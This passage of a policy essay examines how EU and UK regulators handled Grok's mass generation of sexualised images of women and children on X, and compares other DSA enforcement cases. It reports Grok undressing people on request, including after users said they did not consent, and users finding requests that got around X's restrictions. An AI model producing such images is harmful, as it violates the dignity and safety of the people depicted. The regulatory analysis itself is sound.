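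An independent estimate is useful because Musk had sued the group in 2023 over its earlier research on X, though a court dismissed the suit. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41 percent, probably sexualised women. Their estimate is lower than the group's partly because they left out men and children and covered nine days instead of 11.

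### The effect of X's restrictions

The number of images fell considerably after X limited the feature to paying users. After the second round of restrictions, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions covered only Grok's account on X, and in late January people could still make sexual images privately with the Grok app or website.

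Removing the existing pictures was slower. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct URL could open it.

The problem also continued after the first weeks. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images of people after users said those people did not consent. The article doesn't date the tests, so X may have changed Grok again since.

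### The missing risk assessment

The DSA's duty to assess functions with a critical impact before launching them could already have applied to Grok. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation covers whether X assessed Grok's functions and sent the assessment to the Commission before deploying them. It also covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being.

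In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) describes her forthcoming study of X's first three yearly reports, none of which mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". The reports' sections on protecting minors mostly dealt with checking users' ages and keeping children off the platform. Age checks don't protect a child who has never had an account but whose photograph an adult has altered.

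Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", which the DSA also requires the company to assess, although X might argue that Grok is a separate product. She examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and found three variants of Grok. Her argument is very strong for the Grok account, because its pictures were posts on X, but less clear for the standalone app, where a picture may never reach the platform.

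Vergnolle also writes that Grok's users produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That number is the Center's estimate of sexualised images of children. It isn't a minimum, and it doesn't establish that each picture legally counts as child sexual abuse. Her finding about the reports doesn't depend on the figure.

In its 2026 report, X acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But Scott and Jahangir found that X mostly treated this as a risk from content made with other tools and then uploaded to the platform. A company that describes the risk this way will look for better ways to detect uploads, but it also needs to test its own image tool.

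The Commission had not decided the case by early December 2026, more than ten months after opening it. Whether X broke its duty to assess Grok before launch therefore remains legally unsettled, regardless of what X's published reports suggest.

### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom acted sooner than the Commission. It contacted X on 5 January and opened its case a week later under the Online Safety Act, the UK law on harmful online content. It sent X legally binding requests for information the following week. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers used their own accounts and devices to test X and Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Most DSA auditors have avoided this kind of direct testing.

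But British law has a large gap. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act does not generally cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the web, unless the picture is pornographic or users can share it with each other on the service. So Ofcom could investigate the spread of images on X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. Pornographic content requires age checks, but these don't protect the person in the picture. The UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation into how X and xAI, the company behind Grok, developed and deployed it.

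By October, Ofcom had found that people who had not verified their age could see some of the pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed this at once. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. Ofcom then set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content, without making a finding on them, to concentrate on illegal content.

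Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, its equivalent of the Commission's preliminary findings. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. That percentage is higher than the DSA allows. Ofcom started faster and can impose a larger fine, but it has not reached a quick decision either, so the Commission's slowness can't be entirely due to the DSA or to politics in Brussels.

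### What could have prevented the harm

A simple product test would very probably have found the fault. Testers could have asked Grok to undress the people in 50 photographs of consenting adults. Grok did this readily for the public, so it would have done it for testers too. They would not have needed to predict how many people would use the feature or what Musk would post about it.

A requirement that X assess itself offers less protection. X had classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk and omitted Grok from its reports, so it might have approved the feature anyway. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A pre-launch duty would have worked best if someone outside the company had seen the test results, or if the law had banned the release of tools that failed.

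The EU's ban on such tools now supplies the second of these. If it had applied in December 2025, the AI Office could have acted against Grok without first showing that X had misjudged a systemic risk. The ban also covers the standalone app, which British online safety law mostly doesn't cover. But it doesn't require companies to get official approval before launch, so a reckless company could still release a tool and face the consequences later.

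Very fast supervision after launch could have reduced the harm. Output rose about fourteenfold in the nine days from 31 December. An outside analytics company could count the increase, and X could have seen it within hours. By the Center's figures, Grok made an average of 273,000 sexualised images a day. Switching the feature off at the end of 2 January would have prevented about 1.6 million of the three million images, assuming equal output on each of the 11 days. The actual number prevented would have been larger, because use was much lower on the first two days.

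Formal investigations came too late to prevent this harm. The Commission opened its case 18 days after the period in the Center's estimate ended. Ofcom first contacted X before X imposed its first restriction, which may have helped, but there was also a public outcry at the time, and nobody can separate the two effects. For such a sudden harm, supervision has to require the company to watch for warning signs and switch the feature off itself. The regulator can then check whether these measures worked.

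Some of the later problems still needed continuing supervision. A test before launch can't find posts that X has failed to delete, and users kept finding requests that avoided the new restrictions. The case therefore supports both kinds of rule, though control before release offers the better chance of preventing most of the images. It gives much less support to the EU's pre-launch assessment as it worked in 2025, when everything depended on X's own view of whether Grok posed a critical risk.

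Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new ban when it had not vigorously enforced the DSA. She is right that the Commission didn't need to wait for an amendment. Grok had praised Hitler on X in July 2025, so a supervisor could reasonably have asked why that year's risk report didn't mention Grok. But the ban also covers similar tools on small websites, which better enforcement of the DSA would not have covered.

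### Other cases under the DSA

Opening a case or issuing preliminary findings does not establish a breach, and a court can still overturn a fine. The main cases against other companies, and an earlier one against X, have reached different stages.

| Company and duty | Outcome | Time since opening | Change required or made |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: honest design of its blue checkmark, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | About 24 months | Commission accepted an action plan in July 2026 |
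| AliExpress: illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products | Fine of €550 million | Less than three years | None known |
| TikTok: addictive design and the protection of minors | Preliminary findings, February and July 2026 | 24 and 29 months | None required yet |
| TikTok: recommendations that lead users into "rabbit holes" | Preliminary findings, November 2026 | Nearly 33 months | None required yet |
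| Meta: reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation | Binding commitments, November 2026 | 31 months | Simpler forms within four months |
| Meta: scam advertisements | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 31 months | None required yet |

Most of these outcomes took two to three years, but the Commission reached preliminary findings against four pornography sites in about ten months. The Grok investigation has now lasted slightly longer than that.

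The fine on X was the first under the DSA, according to the European Commission's *Daily News* (2025). The Commission said it had considered the nature of the breaches, their gravity for EU users and how long they had lasted. X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and the US government wants to intervene on their side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said it has "a solid case" (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). Meanwhile, the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes X's plan as an important step towards helping researchers monitor the platform's systemic risks.

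The Commission also fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million over the quality of its risk assessment, after finding that the company had relied on general information about online shopping and had not properly examined its own service. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, treats this as evidence that companies can no longer "mark their own homework". Auditors gave negative conclusions on the duty to assess risks only 5 percent of the time in 2025, so it matters that the Commission is willing to judge a company's reasoning.

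The fine did not show whether Temu had become safer. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* described ineffective product checks, weak moderation and an ineffective sanctions system. Assessing a risk and reducing it are separate duties, so a company can pay a fine over its risk assessment and still neglect to reduce the risk.

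### Meta's commitments and scam advertisements

On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted commitments from Meta instead of imposing a fine. Thirteen months earlier, it had preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content or appeal moderation decisions. Reporting took 11 to 20 clicks, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026), and Meta must reduce this to two. Users will be able to pick a common category such as fraud without giving a legal explanation. People who appeal will be able to explain their case and attach up to three files.

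The European Commission gave Meta four months to make these changes, which are now legally binding. They should help a woman who wants to report a sexual deepfake of herself. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) calls the improvements superficial and notes that unjustified account suspensions remain a problem. Her criticism of the commitments' limits is fair, but cutting nine or more clicks is a real improvement for someone in a hurry to get a picture removed.

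Three days later, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. Some of these use AI-generated or altered material to impersonate a public figure and falsely suggest that the person has made money from an investment. A user who clicks typically reaches a fraudulent page that may ask for payment details. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of deceptive advertisements had been viewed billions of times in the EU.

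The Commission found that the risk appeared in Meta's first four yearly reports for Facebook and Instagram and stayed largely unchanged. It says Meta did not sufficiently study the scammers' tactics or adapt its measures against fake accounts that post large numbers of advertisements. If the findings stand, the yearly assessments identified the problem but did not get Meta to reduce it.

Pre-release controls could do little here, because scammers can use any image or voice tool, including one with published weights. A platform can check who is paying for an advertisement without knowing which model produced it. The Commission suggests verifying advertisers, sharing warnings with banks and training the people who review suspicious advertisements. Unlike some possible responses to harmful civic discourse, these measures don't involve judging political opinions.

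### Evidence that harm fell

No measured fall in harm accompanies any of the outcomes in the table. Preliminary findings don't require a company to change anything, so they couldn't be expected to reduce harm yet. For the X fine, the harms include users' exposure to scams by accounts with misleading checkmarks. The useful evidence would be how many people those accounts deceived before and after the action plan. For AliExpress, it would be sales of illegal products, measured the same way each time.

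The best evidence of a reduction in harm comes from Grok, where the number of images fell after X restricted the feature. X made that change under pressure from the public and several governments, before the Commission opened its case. The drop is therefore evidence that a platform can quickly reduce a harm when it wants to, but only weak evidence that the DSA made X act. The count covers only public images on X, so some users may have moved to the private app.

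Christoph argues that early DSA cases made platforms take compliance more seriously even before any fine. This is plausible, because a company that sees its rivals investigated may fix its own faults before it is investigated too. He gives no measure of the effect, though, and fear of enforcement can also lead a company to remove lawful posts.

Regulators could measure much of this with existing research methods. For Grok, they could repeat the Center's sample of 20,000 images every few months, using the same definition and adding checks on consent where possible. If the number showing children fell from 101 to about 20, the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance. For Meta, the Commission could count views of scam advertisements again a year after any final decision, but it would also need to compare the change with trends elsewhere, since scammers may move to another platform.

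Enforcement so far has dealt little with false answers or political persuasion. The fines concern transparency and illegal products, and most of the preliminary findings concern children, product design or scams. The closest case is the Commission's investigation, opened in December 2024, of how TikTok managed risks to elections and civic discourse. It was still under way when the Commission accepted TikTok's separate commitments on advertising, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. The published penalties therefore don't support the fear that the Commission would use fines to remove lawful opinions, but they also provide no example of the DSA making a chatbot's election answers more accurate.

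### The AI Office's first months

The AI Office has had formal powers over general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and require changes. It can also make a developer's promises binding, much as the Commission did with Meta's under the DSA.

Writing in May, Christoph saw the office's first requests for information as an important choice. The office could ask every company that had signed the Code of Practice to show how it was keeping its commitments, or wait until something went wrong. Routine requests would probably be better for information harms, because a company might then have to explain weak results in one language before voters encountered them. The Commission has said that companies outside the Code should expect more requests, and Christoph names Meta as the most prominent such company.

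The DSA's history suggests that fines under the AI Act's model rules won't come soon. The DSA's first duties for very large services began in August 2023. The Commission opened its case against X about four months later and fined it two years after that. At the same pace, the first fine under the AI Act's model rules would come around the end of 2028. The AI Office also prefers to begin with dialogue, so outsiders may never learn about some of the changes it secures.

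Staffing may slow enforcement further. Christoph notes that the DSA team began with more people and with years of experience in competition cases. He cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Omnibus has also given the office many AI systems to supervise, in addition to models.

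A small office could sensibly begin by enforcing the ban on intimate-image tools. Measuring whether a model manipulates people can require thousands of participants, but a few officials can test an image tool in a day with photographs of consenting adults. They could start with Grok's app and website, which X's January restrictions did not cover.
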